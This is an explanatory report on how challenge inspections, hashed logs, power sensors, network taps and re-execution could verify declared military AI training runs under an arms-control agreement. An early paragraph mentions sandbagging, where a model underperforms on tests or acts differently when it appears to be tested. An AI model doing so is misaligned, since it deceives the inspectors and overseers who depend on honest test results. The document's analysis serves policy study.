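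Inspectors would have their own reasons to distrust the results. A model may underperform on a test, either because its owner trained it to or because it behaves differently when it appears to be under test. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the unsolved problems of testing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent for predicting harmful behaviour. Researchers are trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

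Checking some capability rules would reveal less secret information than checking others. If states banned models that help users make nerve agent, inspectors could ask the ministry's model about chemistry, and the answers would probably reveal little about its ability to translate. But if states limited skill at cyberattack, and the model was a cyber weapon, the test would measure the ability the state wanted to hide.

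A rule that requires testing a model would be easier to check than one that limits the test results. The state could have its own cleared staff run an agreed set of tests and show inspectors when they ran them, without disclosing the scores. Inspectors would learn that the tests took place but not whether the model was safe. They would also still need some assurance that the state had tested the right model.

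OpenAI's agreement with the War Department offers a partial precedent for outside checks on a classified system. The company says it can independently verify that the military respects its limits on use because it runs its own safety software in the cloud. But OpenAI is an American supplier whose staff have American clearances, and its claim comes from its own account of the contract. The War Department has not agreed to similar checks by foreign inspectors.

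### When the computer is the object of inspection

Paragraph 48 of the CWC's inspection rules lets a state cover its computers and log them off. In a data centre, inspectors come to examine the computers, so a state that used this right in full could cover every rack and claim to have followed an accepted procedure.

Covering equipment and logging off computers would limit inspectors to different degrees. A cover over the racks would prevent even a chip count, but inspectors could still see the eight chips in a logged-off server if the host opened the case. If they were checking the compute of a run, logging off would deny them the logs, but they could still read the electricity meter and follow the network cables. Logging off would make it impossible to check a capability rule, because inspectors must be able to query a model to test it.

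The difficulty is therefore smaller than a plain reading of paragraph 48 suggests, at least for rules about quantity. A chip count and a power reading would be much the same whether the ministry was training a translator or a cyber weapon, so inspectors could use them to check quantity without learning the purpose. For the same reason, inspectors could learn very little about behaviour from them.

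An AI agreement could keep paragraph 48's protection for computers outside the declared cluster, such as those staff use to read intelligence reports. It would have to withdraw the right to cover the cluster itself, and replace the right to log off with some way to check the run's records. The inspectors would then need to know where the cluster ends. If a cable ran from the declared hall to a locked one, they could reasonably ask what it connected to.

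### No forbidden substance

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, raise an objection that applies to any AI inspection modelled on chemical or nuclear ones. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same cluster can train medical models and cyber weapons. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. They would also lack a physical signal to measure, which Fujimoto and Benz illustrate with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. A chip working on a banned model emits nothing that distinguishes it from a chip working on a permitted one.

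The contrast with chemical weapons is somewhat overdrawn, because chemical inspectors may also have to judge what a material is for. Sarin is an easy case, but a tank of chlorine could be for treating water or filling shells. The treaty deals with this partly by using quantity thresholds, such as the 200-tonne threshold for routine inspections of Schedule 3 plants. Still, chemical inspectors can at least identify the chlorine, even when its purpose is disputed.

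A compute threshold applies the same idea to AI. Under the illustrative rule, the ministry has to declare any run above 10²⁵ FLOP whatever the model is for, so inspectors never have to decide whether translation is harmless. Harack and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. The threshold answers the objection well for inspectors at the site, but negotiators still have to choose the figure and keep it up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, much faster than chemical weapons have.

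The threshold also does not remove the need for inspectors to examine the computation. The ministry could stop its run after 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save the weights and start what it calls a new run from them. Doing this three times would split the training into four runs, each below the threshold, and produce the same model. An agreement could prevent this by counting all the compute used to train a model, but inspectors would then need to know which weights each run had started from.

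## Would the evidence survive until inspectors got in?

To check the ministry's training run, inspectors would need logs and perhaps weights. These are computer files, and a state could delete most of the evidence of a training run in an afternoon. Under the CWC's timetable, a state can know which site is under suspicion five days before it admits inspectors. Chemical inspectors can tolerate this delay partly because chemical work leaves traces that are hard to remove in that time.

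### What chemical work leaves behind

A nerve agent may not last five days in the open. The US National Response Team, a group of federal agencies that plans for chemical spills, estimates that liquid sarin persists for two to 24 hours, and its vapour for minutes to hours. If someone spilled sarin on the day the inspectors landed, it would probably be gone by hour 108.

But sarin breaks down into other chemicals, including isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (IMPA) and methylphosphonic acid (MPA). Munro (1999) reviewed what happens to chemical weapons agents in the environment and concluded that some breakdown products last long enough to indicate that an agent was once there. IMPA points to sarin in particular, while MPA is less specific because several nerve agents break down into it.

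Mustard agent can last much longer than sarin. Some forms of mustard agent can remain in soil for up to 10 years, according to a review discussed in *Commentary on: a review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans* (Shadboorestan, 2012).

To find such residues, inspectors wipe a surface or collect soil, waste or liquid, extract the chemicals and identify them with the portable analyser described earlier. The analyser can only handle chemicals that vaporise when heated. The breakdown acids vaporise poorly, so a chemist must first convert them into related compounds, which Tucker notes makes each test take longer. Off-site laboratories have more sensitive methods that, according to Chromatography Today, can detect these acids at less than one part per billion, or less than a gram in 1,000 tonnes of soil. The 20-day deadline for the draft report leaves time for this analysis.

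Residues do not always turn up where inspectors look. Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard agent on the Iranian town of Sardasht in 1987. Decades later, *Investigation of long-term hazards of chemical weapon agents* found no trace of the agent in the area's soil or water, but found small amounts of its breakdown products in a tree. A few clean samples are therefore weak evidence that a site had no chemical weapons.

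### Evidence found years later in Syria

Inspectors in Syria have found chemical evidence that survived after the government that hid it fell. Samples they took in April 2025 at a previously undeclared site contained signs of nerve agents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). In January 2026 a team went to a site near Aleppo to look for 75 undeclared cylinders. The cylinders were gone, but over a dozen large containers were still there and the team took eight samples, according to the transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

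In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syrian officials also announced the discovery of sarin ingredients and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals (Karabacak, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026).

Like the 2025 visits, these finds depended on the cooperation of the new government, which gave inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to its representative, cited in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Even so, the finds show that evidence of a chemical weapons programme can survive a delay of years, not just days.

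### Files leave no such residue

By the previous section's estimate, the ministry's model might have 520 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The CWC's exit watch would not catch the drive, because it exempts departing staff and their private cars from search. Searching everyone would be very intrusive and would still not stop data from leaving over a network.

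A state can copy a model's weights to another site while leaving the original in place, which it cannot do with a chemical shell. Inspectors who find the weights at one site therefore cannot conclude that there are none elsewhere.

Specialists can sometimes recover deleted files, but inspectors could not rely on this and would need such specialists on their team. Tucker's workshop noted in 2002 that the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing. Its inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their own skills allowed, and the inspected state could limit their access to computer records. The OPCW had also left digital cameras off its list of approved equipment because electronic images were too easy to manipulate, so inspectors used instant film. It would have much stronger doubts about a log file supplied by the state under suspicion.

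A missing file is also weaker evidence of guilt than a freshly scrubbed laboratory. Operators have ordinary reasons to delete checkpoints, the copies of the weights that they save during training. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes. If the ministry kept one five-terabyte checkpoint a day, its 90-day run would produce 450 terabytes. Unless an agreement required the ministry to keep these files, it could truthfully say it had deleted them to save space.

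Faster access would not solve the problem. A state must let inspectors into most declared chemical sites within 27 hours of their arrival, and even that deadline would leave ample time to delete files. An agreement could require the state to preserve everything from the moment of the request, but inspectors could not tell whether it had complied.

### What would still be there

The data centre itself would survive the wait. The ministry's 10,000 chips sit in 1,250 servers. If each server weighs 130 kilograms, removing them all would mean moving about 160 tonnes, and the lorries would have to pass the exit watch. The transformers and cooling plant would be even harder to remove. Inspectors who arrived at hour 108 could probably still establish how much computing the site could do.

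Inspectors could also check records held by other organisations. An electricity company's bills might show that the site used about 26,000 megawatt-hours over the 90 days, which is what a 12-megawatt load would consume. Suppliers' invoices could show when the chips arrived. The state could press a domestic supplier to change its records, but it would have to do the same with several organisations and make the altered records agree. A base that generates its own electricity would have no outside bill to check.

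None of these records would show inspectors what the chips had calculated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests watching data centres from outside for clues in their power draw, heat and network traffic. But heat disperses and leaves nothing to sample, so a monitor has to be in place during the run to measure it.

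The people who worked on the run would know what it was for and could remember for years. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work, because this depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. In August 2025 the OPCW obtained previously undisclosed information about Syria's programme from interviews with former officials, after the government they had served was gone. Staff at a working intelligence site would risk prosecution for giving a foreign inspector similar information.

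Syria's new authorities also told the OPCW that they did not know enough to identify what their predecessors had left undeclared. A government can lose track of its own programme when the people who ran it leave, so even a cooperative state might be unable to explain an AI training run several years later.

### Fixing the record in advance

The main remedy is to make the state commit to a record before anyone suspects it of anything. It can do this without handing over the record, by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used version, gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

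Suppose the ministry's data centre writes a daily log of which chips ran, for how long and on what job. At midnight it hashes the log and sends the hash to the treaty body, which stores it with the date and returns a signed receipt. The log stays in the data centre.

The log for day 40 reads "10,000 chips, 24 hours, translation run", and its hash begins with 9f3a (an invented value). Eight months later, another state alleges that the ministry was training something else that day. Inspectors ask for the log, calculate its hash themselves and compare all 64 characters with the ones the treaty body received on day 40. The result depends on what the ministry did:

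| What the ministry did | What the inspectors find |
|---|---|
| Wrote a true log and kept it | The hashes match |
| Wrote a true log, then changed it after the accusation | The hashes differ |
| Wrote a true log, then deleted it | The treaty body has a hash, but there is no log |
| Wrote a false log on day 40 and kept it | The hashes match |

A match proves that the log is the one the ministry had on day 40, because an altered log would have a different hash. It doesn't prove that the log was true, because the ministry calculated the hash only from the words in the file. If the chips had been training a cyber weapon and the log recorded something else, the hashes would still match.

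Existing software, described in *AIBoMGen* (2026), makes the same comparison. A checker uploads a dataset or model, and the software calculates its hash and compares it with the recorded one. *MathLedger* (2026) describes hashed records of machine-learning experiments and warns that they verify the integrity of the files but do not establish that the claims in the files are true.

A secret site's daily log may be so predictable that a rival could guess its contents, hash each guess and see which one matched. The site can prevent this by adding a long random number to the log before hashing it, and keeping that number with the log. It should also send a hash every day, whether or not a run is under way, because hashes sent only during training would reveal when the site was training. Daley warns that a series of even very limited reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments.

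If each log also includes the previous day's hash, the site cannot later insert or remove a day without breaking the chain of hashes. Such a record is called tamper-evident because others can detect changes to it, though they may not be able to prevent them. The treaty body would need less than 12 kilobytes to store a year of daily SHA-256 hashes.

A hash also can't recover a deleted log. An agreement would have to say how long the state must keep its records and treat a missing record as a breach in itself. Since disks can fail without any cheating, the state could keep a second copy on its own territory, in a store that both sides had sealed.

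### Making a false record harder to keep up

Without hashes, the ministry could wait for an accusation and then write whatever log suited it. Hashes would force it to decide on day 40 what to falsify, before it knew what inspectors would ask or what other evidence they would have. For example, a log showing 6,000 chips in use would look inconsistent with an electricity bill for 10,000.

The lie becomes harder to maintain if the site also records cryptographic commitments to the model. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in their memory, which Scher and Thiergart estimate is one to five years away. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sketches a more detailed record, with commitments to the weights and data at each training step, but acknowledges that a naive version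 would be far too long and slow to check. With such records, inspectors could test whether the declared data and code produce the recorded weights, instead of relying on a description in a log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checking logs from a sample of chips in this way.

These schemes depend on instruments that record what the chips do. If a state tampered with those instruments, a challenge inspection would at least have something physical to look for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has interfered with remote monitoring. Like chemical residue in a drain, a broken seal or an altered circuit board is harder to get rid of than a computer file, although a skilled state might repair the damage before inspectors arrived.

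### Asking about a past run without earlier records

Challenge inspections would still be useful without continuous recording, since inspectors could clear a site that had too few chips or too little electricity for the alleged run. If the agreement required states to declare large clusters as well as runs, an undeclared hall with 10,000 chips would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had done. Such a requirement would matter most at hidden sites, because they would not be sending hashes to anyone.

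If a site could have carried out a suspected training run, an inspection alone would rarely settle whether it did. An honest ministry that happened to keep its checkpoints could offer to repeat part of the training in front of inspectors. If it had deleted them, it would have little to offer, and inspectors could not distinguish it from a ministry that had deleted them to hide a violation. An AI agreement would therefore need to require declared sites to record each run from the start, with challenge inspections to check the records. The draft superintelligence treaty goes further and has states accept continuous on-site verification of chip use, citing the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance.

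Recording would also help detect banned runs earlier. Daley points out that if a run is detected after the state has trained and copied the model, the treaty body learns of the run but gets no warning. He therefore wants chips to report during training, and a rapid challenge process. Daily hashes alone would not provide a warning, because the treaty body could not read the underlying logs until it asked to see them.

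## Can instruments confirm a declared training run without revealing it?

Daily hashes would stop the ministry from rewriting its logs, but inspectors would still need to know whether the logs were true when the ministry wrote them. Instruments could help if they worked like the information barriers for warheads, measuring what the chips do but showing inspectors only an agreed result. No complete barrier like this exists for AI training. Researchers have designed most of the parts and tested a few, mainly on computers whose operators were not trying to deceive them.

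### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, which they call layers. To cheat, a state would have to get past all of them.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips keep a signed record of what they run | The chips may have flaws or hidden functions |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data that chips exchange | Nobody has a complete method for checking a run from these copies |
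| Analogue sensors | Devices measure power or heat, and a trusted cluster repeats parts of the run | The measurements are imprecise, and a state might fake the records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

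States could start on the last three layers fairly soon because those layers need little new equipment. The first three are technical, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors both produce data that somebody has to analyse in secret, probably in a trusted cluster, so a state that corrupted the cluster could defeat both layers.

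### Measuring power

Power sensors are the easiest instruments to add to an existing cluster, since they do not access its data. A meter for the whole site can be used to estimate the maximum compute used. A sensor on each chip or server can also help identify the type of work, because training and running a model draw power in different patterns.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes two ways to use these patterns. In the first, a program learns to recognise training in general. In the second, inspectors with temporary access to the operator's chips record a signature for each permitted job and compare later readings with it. For the first, the paper cites a test by Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured the current drawn by a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. Their program told training apart from other work with 97 per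 cent accuracy, even for families of models it had not encountered. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent across nine types of GPU, but they used the chips' own readings, which a dishonest operator might alter.

An accuracy of 97 per cent could still produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors take 1,000 readings in a hall that only runs finished models. If the program is equally accurate on training and other work, it will label about 30 of those readings as training. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms, since a large training run lasts for weeks, but they would need to know how often other work causes long ones. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. It also found no systematic tests against operators who disguise training.

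Detecting that the chips were training a model would do little to confirm the ministry's declaration, because the ministry already says they were, and power readings cannot show what the model was for. Sensors would be more useful for checking that other halls were not training anything and for estimating how much computation the declared cluster did.

For that estimate, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for a declared job that runs more slowly than it should, or chips that use more power than the job needs. Either could mean the chips are also running other work. Inspectors would first have to know how fast an efficient operator could run the job, which researchers cannot yet predict well enough. A state could also pad its declared program with calculations the chips never perform, and use the spare capacity for secret work.

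Sensors would reveal when the ministry was training and how hard its chips were working. Very frequent readings could also reveal the length of each training step, which might help a rival estimate the model's size. Hourly averages would reveal less but make the work harder to identify. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes the coarseness of such readings as an advantage where states worry about leaks.

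To keep the margin of error small, inspectors might need a sensor on every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. They could use one sensor per rack if they accepted a larger margin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection, but not yet for identifying AI work.

### Tapping the network

During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange partial results. Baker and colleagues propose taps that would copy a random sample of this traffic, including the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. A secure computer would then check whether the sample matched the declared run. An undeclared run would also produce traffic, so the taps could provide evidence that none took place, as well as evidence about the declared run.

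Taps could tell inspectors much more than power sensors, but they have three drawbacks:

- The fastest links are inside the servers or packaged with the chips, so engineers would have to redesign hardware to tap them all. Taps further out would miss some of the traffic.
- If the chips encrypt their traffic, the host must supply the keys to the computer that analyses it.
- The copies could contain training data and parts of the model, so they would be as sensitive as the run itself.

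Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping the cables between the data centre and the outside world instead. They build on an idea from Harack and colleagues, who call such a monitored boundary a "digital perimeter". Their gateway would work as follows:

1. The gateway copies everything that enters or leaves, and calculates hashes of it.
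2. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the host keeps the data.
3. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the host a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The host repeats the calculation to make sure that the gateway is sending correct hashes and nothing else.
4. The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the host to put the matching data into a secure cluster for checking.

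Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made. The gateway also rewrites parts of the traffic where the host could hide a message, and releases data on a fixed schedule so that the host cannot send one through timing. It is meant to stop the host from getting a model out, even if the host secretly trained one.

This would suit a commercial service better than a military site. If military planners worked in the same building as the cluster, they could use a secret model without sending anything through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway does not directly prevent secret work inside the data centre. At the ministry's site, inspectors would want the boundary to fit tightly around the cluster, with all its users outside.

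Some data could also still get out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 chips answering users' requests at full capacity could hide about 40 megabits of data per second in the answers. At that rate, a one-terabyte model, about the size of the ministry's, could be smuggled out in under three days. With 10,000 chips, it would take about 46 days on the same assumptions. This is a worst case, and a cluster that only trained models would send out far fewer answers that could hide data.

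These figures are estimates because nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that others have built similar traffic-cleaning equipment that works at the higher speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want security specialists to try to break the design.

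### Repeating part of the run

Re-execution is the most direct test of a declared run, because inspectors have part of it done again and compare the results. A scheme based on the one that Baker and colleagues outline might work like this:

1. Before training starts, the ministry sends the treaty body hashes of its program and training data. The treaty body replies with a random number, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
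2. During the run, the ministry regularly saves a checkpoint and sends the treaty body its hash.
3. Inspectors choose some intervals between neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. For each interval, the ministry loads the first checkpoint, the program and the relevant data into the trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
5. The cluster repeats that part of the training and compares its result with the second checkpoint.
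6. It reports either a match or a mismatch.

Inspectors learn from a match that the recorded program and data turn one checkpoint into the next, without seeing the program, the data or the checkpoints. They do not learn what the model is for, but under the illustrative rule they would not need to know.

Inspectors could check a small sample of the intervals between checkpoints. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false and inspectors tested 50 at random, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. The intervals would have to be short, however, because a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips would need 100 hours to repeat one hour's work by 10,000 chips. The ministry would therefore have to store more checkpoints.

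#### Honest mismatches

An honest ministry might still get a mismatch. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can affect the answer. A computer that keeps only seven digits calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0, because it rounds away the 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Chips working together may add up their partial results in a different order each time, and the differences can grow as training continues.

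*OVIG* (2026) notes that this makes exact repetition difficult in systems tuned for speed. An agreement could require the ministry to use software that always runs calculations in the same order, which might slow its training. Otherwise the cluster would have to accept small differences, which a cheating state could exploit. According to *OVIG*, checks that compare only the end of each interval can be vulnerable to this, especially when the intervals are long. It proposes comparing gradients, the adjustments that the program calculates during training, while allowing for ordinary differences between chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes checkpoint replay as needing few resources but providing only statistical guarantees.

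At a secret site, a false mismatch would also put the ministry's secrets at risk, because the ministry would have to explain the discrepancy, probably by revealing more about the run. Negotiators might therefore prefer a wide tolerance, even though it would make cheating easier to hide.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that let others check a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs, might eventually avoid this problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes rapid progress on proofs for running finished models, but producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation.

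#### Fake records

A match would prove little if the ministry could fake the records. For example, it could hide previously prepared weights in the "data" and submit a program that copies them instead of doing any training. The trusted cluster would run the program, get the same weights and report a match.

The ministry could also join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Every interval would pass except the one containing the join, which a random sample would probably miss.

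Baker and colleagues suggest several defences. If the ministry cannot choose the starting weights or the order of the data, it will have more trouble preparing a false sequence in advance. The cluster could quickly test every interval for sudden jumps in the weights. It could also check whether each checkpoint does especially well on the examples it has just been trained on, as is normal during training. Inspectors' software would also have to examine the ministry's program for tricks.

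Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and Baker and colleagues accept that a state might invent new attacks. Fixing the order of the data also does not work for some forms of reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run, so there is no complete dataset to shuffle beforehand.

#### Work left out of the records

Even genuine records show only that the declared run took place. The same chips could have trained another model when they were not training the translator, so inspectors would have to combine re-execution with measurements from sensors or taps. Suppose re-execution shows that an interval should take 100 chip-hours, but sensors show that the chips worked for 140. The other 40 might have gone to a secret run or to repeating work after a breakdown, and the ministry would have to account for them.

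### Records kept by the chips

Some chips can already produce a signed record of the software they run, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Such features give the clearest view of a chip's work, but inspectors would have to trust its designer and manufacturer, who might be in the inspected state. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own versions of these features and those of its rival AMD. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions offer limited protection against physical attack and are generally unsuitable for large-scale training. Developing new governance features would take 18 months to four years, and enough operators would need another four years to install them, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of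 AI Compute*. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million chips at $120 billion.

### Who guards the trusted cluster?

Re-execution depends on a computer that can read the ministry's records without passing them on. In Baker and colleagues' version of the trusted cluster, the inspectors supply and operate the machines, and the host controls the room. The host limits what the cluster can send out, supervises the operators and searches them when they leave. It may also shield the room against radio signals. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre that both sides have verified.

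In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, Cankaya puts the cluster inside the host's site so that secret records never leave it, even in encrypted form. Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes in the draft. It proposes at least three sets of machines from different suppliers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set receives the same records and runs the same check, and the result leaves the room only if all the sets produce the same result. The whole installation might fit in three racks.

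The fast chips needed for re-execution are too complex for either side to be sure they are safe. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a much simpler computer, which gives them the inputs but not the host's claimed result. The fast chips do the calculation, and the simple computer compares their answer with the claimed result. A rigged chip could not just repeat the claimed result, because it would not have that result.

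Even a yes-or-no result can reveal a secret if inspectors may ask any question. They could ask, for example, whether the training data includes messages from their own country's embassy. The two sides would have to agree on the tests in advance, and the cluster could be configured to run only programs that both had signed.

Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to examine old records with new software, so that a cheating state could not prepare for every test. But an intelligence agency would have to agree to keep its records available for tests that nobody had written yet. It could refuse to sign a new test, though inspectors might then suspect that the test would have exposed something.

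The inspectors' machines could also leak information through deliberate faults. If a machine reported a fault whenever it found a certain phrase in the data, each fault would reveal one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate if the machines exceed it. He warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, because the inspectors' machines would handle the weights and training data.

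There is a partial precedent for running agreed code on private data. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect the same code and then run it on data they did not want to show each other. The participants wanted to cooperate, whereas rival governments would also have to consider whether the other side had tampered with the machines.

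### Foreign devices in a secret hall

Baker and colleagues warn that sensors and taps could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Their precautions, such as using simple designs and taking apart a random sample of devices, resemble those for warhead barriers. But Cankaya notes that after three decades of work, nuclear specialists have succeeded only in making extremely simple electronics that both sides trust. In one experiment, researchers hid a malicious function by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding parts or altering the chip's layout.

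A security officer would probably object least to a sensor clamped around a power cable. It need not connect to the secret network, and it could store its readings until inspectors collected them. A tap would have to be installed in the network itself. The splitter in Cankaya's design is only fused glass, which the host could check under a microscope, but the attached processor would be much harder to check. The host might insist that its own cleared staff install everything while inspectors watched.

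Some secret networks have no outside connection, and a gateway that sent out a continuous stream of hashes would create one. Cankaya and colleagues' splitter would let the host see everything sent over this link, but some security officers might still refuse to allow the link. A daily hash of the site's log would be easier to accept, because an official could print its 64 characters and carry them out by hand.

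The trusted cluster is more difficult because it has to hold the secret records. At a company's data centre, the records might reveal trade secrets. At the ministry's site, they might include intercepted messages that reveal how an intelligence agency obtained them, and the law might bar anyone without clearance from seeing them. A rival's inspectors would not get clearance, so they would have to operate their machines without seeing any of the data.

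That might work as long as every interval matched, but somebody would have to look more closely at any mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what human auditors see, and possibly isolating volunteers, an idea they take from Harack and colleagues. Baker's group also suggests using AI agents, whose memory the two sides could wipe afterwards, but is unsure when such agents would be reliable enough.

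After the inspection, both sides would want the machines that had handled secret records, as with the processing module in the British and Norwegian warhead barrier. Inspectors could again examine unused copies instead, but a cluster of 100 AI chips would cost $3 million at the price Baker and colleagues use, $30,000 per chip, and the inspectors might lose the cluster after one visit.

The two sides might reuse the machines if they could prove that the memory was clean. Cankaya describes a test for an ordinary AI server that might be adapted. The inspectors fill the server's memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it within a short time limit. If the server returns the right data in time, its memory has no room left for anything else. Filling the fast memory might take tens of minutes and the disks several hours. Engineers have begun to test the idea, but researchers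 do not yet know how much data a state could keep in spare storage that the test does not reach.

### What states could use in 2026

Inspectors today could count chips, read electricity meters, and use power sensors to estimate roughly what the chips were doing. They could not rely on network taps or a trusted cluster to confirm the ministry's run. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes many of the approaches as not yet ready for large-scale use. Recent work has concentrated on proving which finished model is running, and the workshop named evidence about training as a direction for future research.

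Baker and colleagues list what is still missing, including the trusted clusters and reliable tests for fake records. They want pilot projects, then test attacks by skilled opponents such as intelligence agencies, and only then mass production. They found modest funding, including $4.1 million in grants for one family of monitoring devices in 2024, about the price of 140 leading chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats inspections as a substitute for technology that is not ready. Other proposals also rely heavily on people. Of the eight plans for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only three include repeating declared work.

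Inspectors who lack good instruments could perhaps read the logs themselves in the control room of a commercial data centre. They would need managed access at a classified site because the state would not allow this. Inspections are therefore least able to make up for missing instruments at the sites with the most serious secrets.

If nobody can check certain chips adequately, the last resort Koopmanschap and Barten describe is to switch them off and verify that they stay off. At a known site, an ordinary power meter could do most of the verification and would reveal almost nothing about any model. But the ministry would lose the use of its cluster, and inspectors would still not know whether its declaration about the translator was true.

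## How would an inspection of a declared military training run proceed?

Inspectors may be able to clear the ministry's translation run by counting chips, even without network taps or a trusted cluster. This section uses an invented inspection, under a version of the CWC's procedure, to illustrate how they might do so. No treaty provides for such an inspection.

### The site and the accusation

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the earlier examples, and requires states to declare their large clusters and every run on them. The ministry has declared a cluster of 10,000 chips and one 90-day run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It switched the cluster on for the first time on day 1 of the run.

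The site's main halls contain 1,000 racks, the cabinets that hold computers. Of these, 625 racks each hold two AI servers, with eight chips per server. The other 375 hold storage, network equipment and ordinary computers. A separate locked hall has 40 more racks, where the ministry says it keeps the intercepted messages it used as training data.

On day 95, a rival state requests a challenge inspection. Its satellites have probably spotted the site, which draws 12 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. But satellites cannot count the chips inside, and the rival suspects that the site holds 20,000 chips and that the run exceeded the limit.

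The timetable follows the CWC's rules for declared sites.

| Time | Step | CWC measure |
|---|---|---|
| Day 95 | The rival state requests the inspection | Kept, but the accusation must include a figure |
| Day 97, 8 a.m. | The team lands | Kept |
| Day 97, by 8 p.m. | The ministry starts recording vehicles that leave | Kept |
| Day 98, by 8 a.m. | The team reaches the perimeter | Changed to include cables |
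| Day 98, by 11 a.m. | The briefing ends and access begins | Changed to include a sealed list of racks |
| Days 98 to 100 | Inspectors count chips and open racks | Changed, with no covers over AI servers |
| Day 100 | One inspector enters the locked hall | Kept |
| Days 100 and 101 | Inspectors check records and interview staff | Changed |
| Day 101, 11 p.m. | The 84 hours run out | Kept |
| Within 30 days | The team completes its final report | Kept, with agreed wording for unclear results |

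### How much the chips could have done

The inspectors can calculate a ceiling on the site's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run. Peak speed is what a chip would achieve if it never had to wait for data. At an assumed peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10,000 chips could do at most this much in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

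This ceiling is less than 10²⁶, so a verified chip count and duration would settle the accusation. The inspectors would not need to know which program the chips ran. The ceiling covers everything the chips did in that time, so it also rules out a secret second run above the limit.

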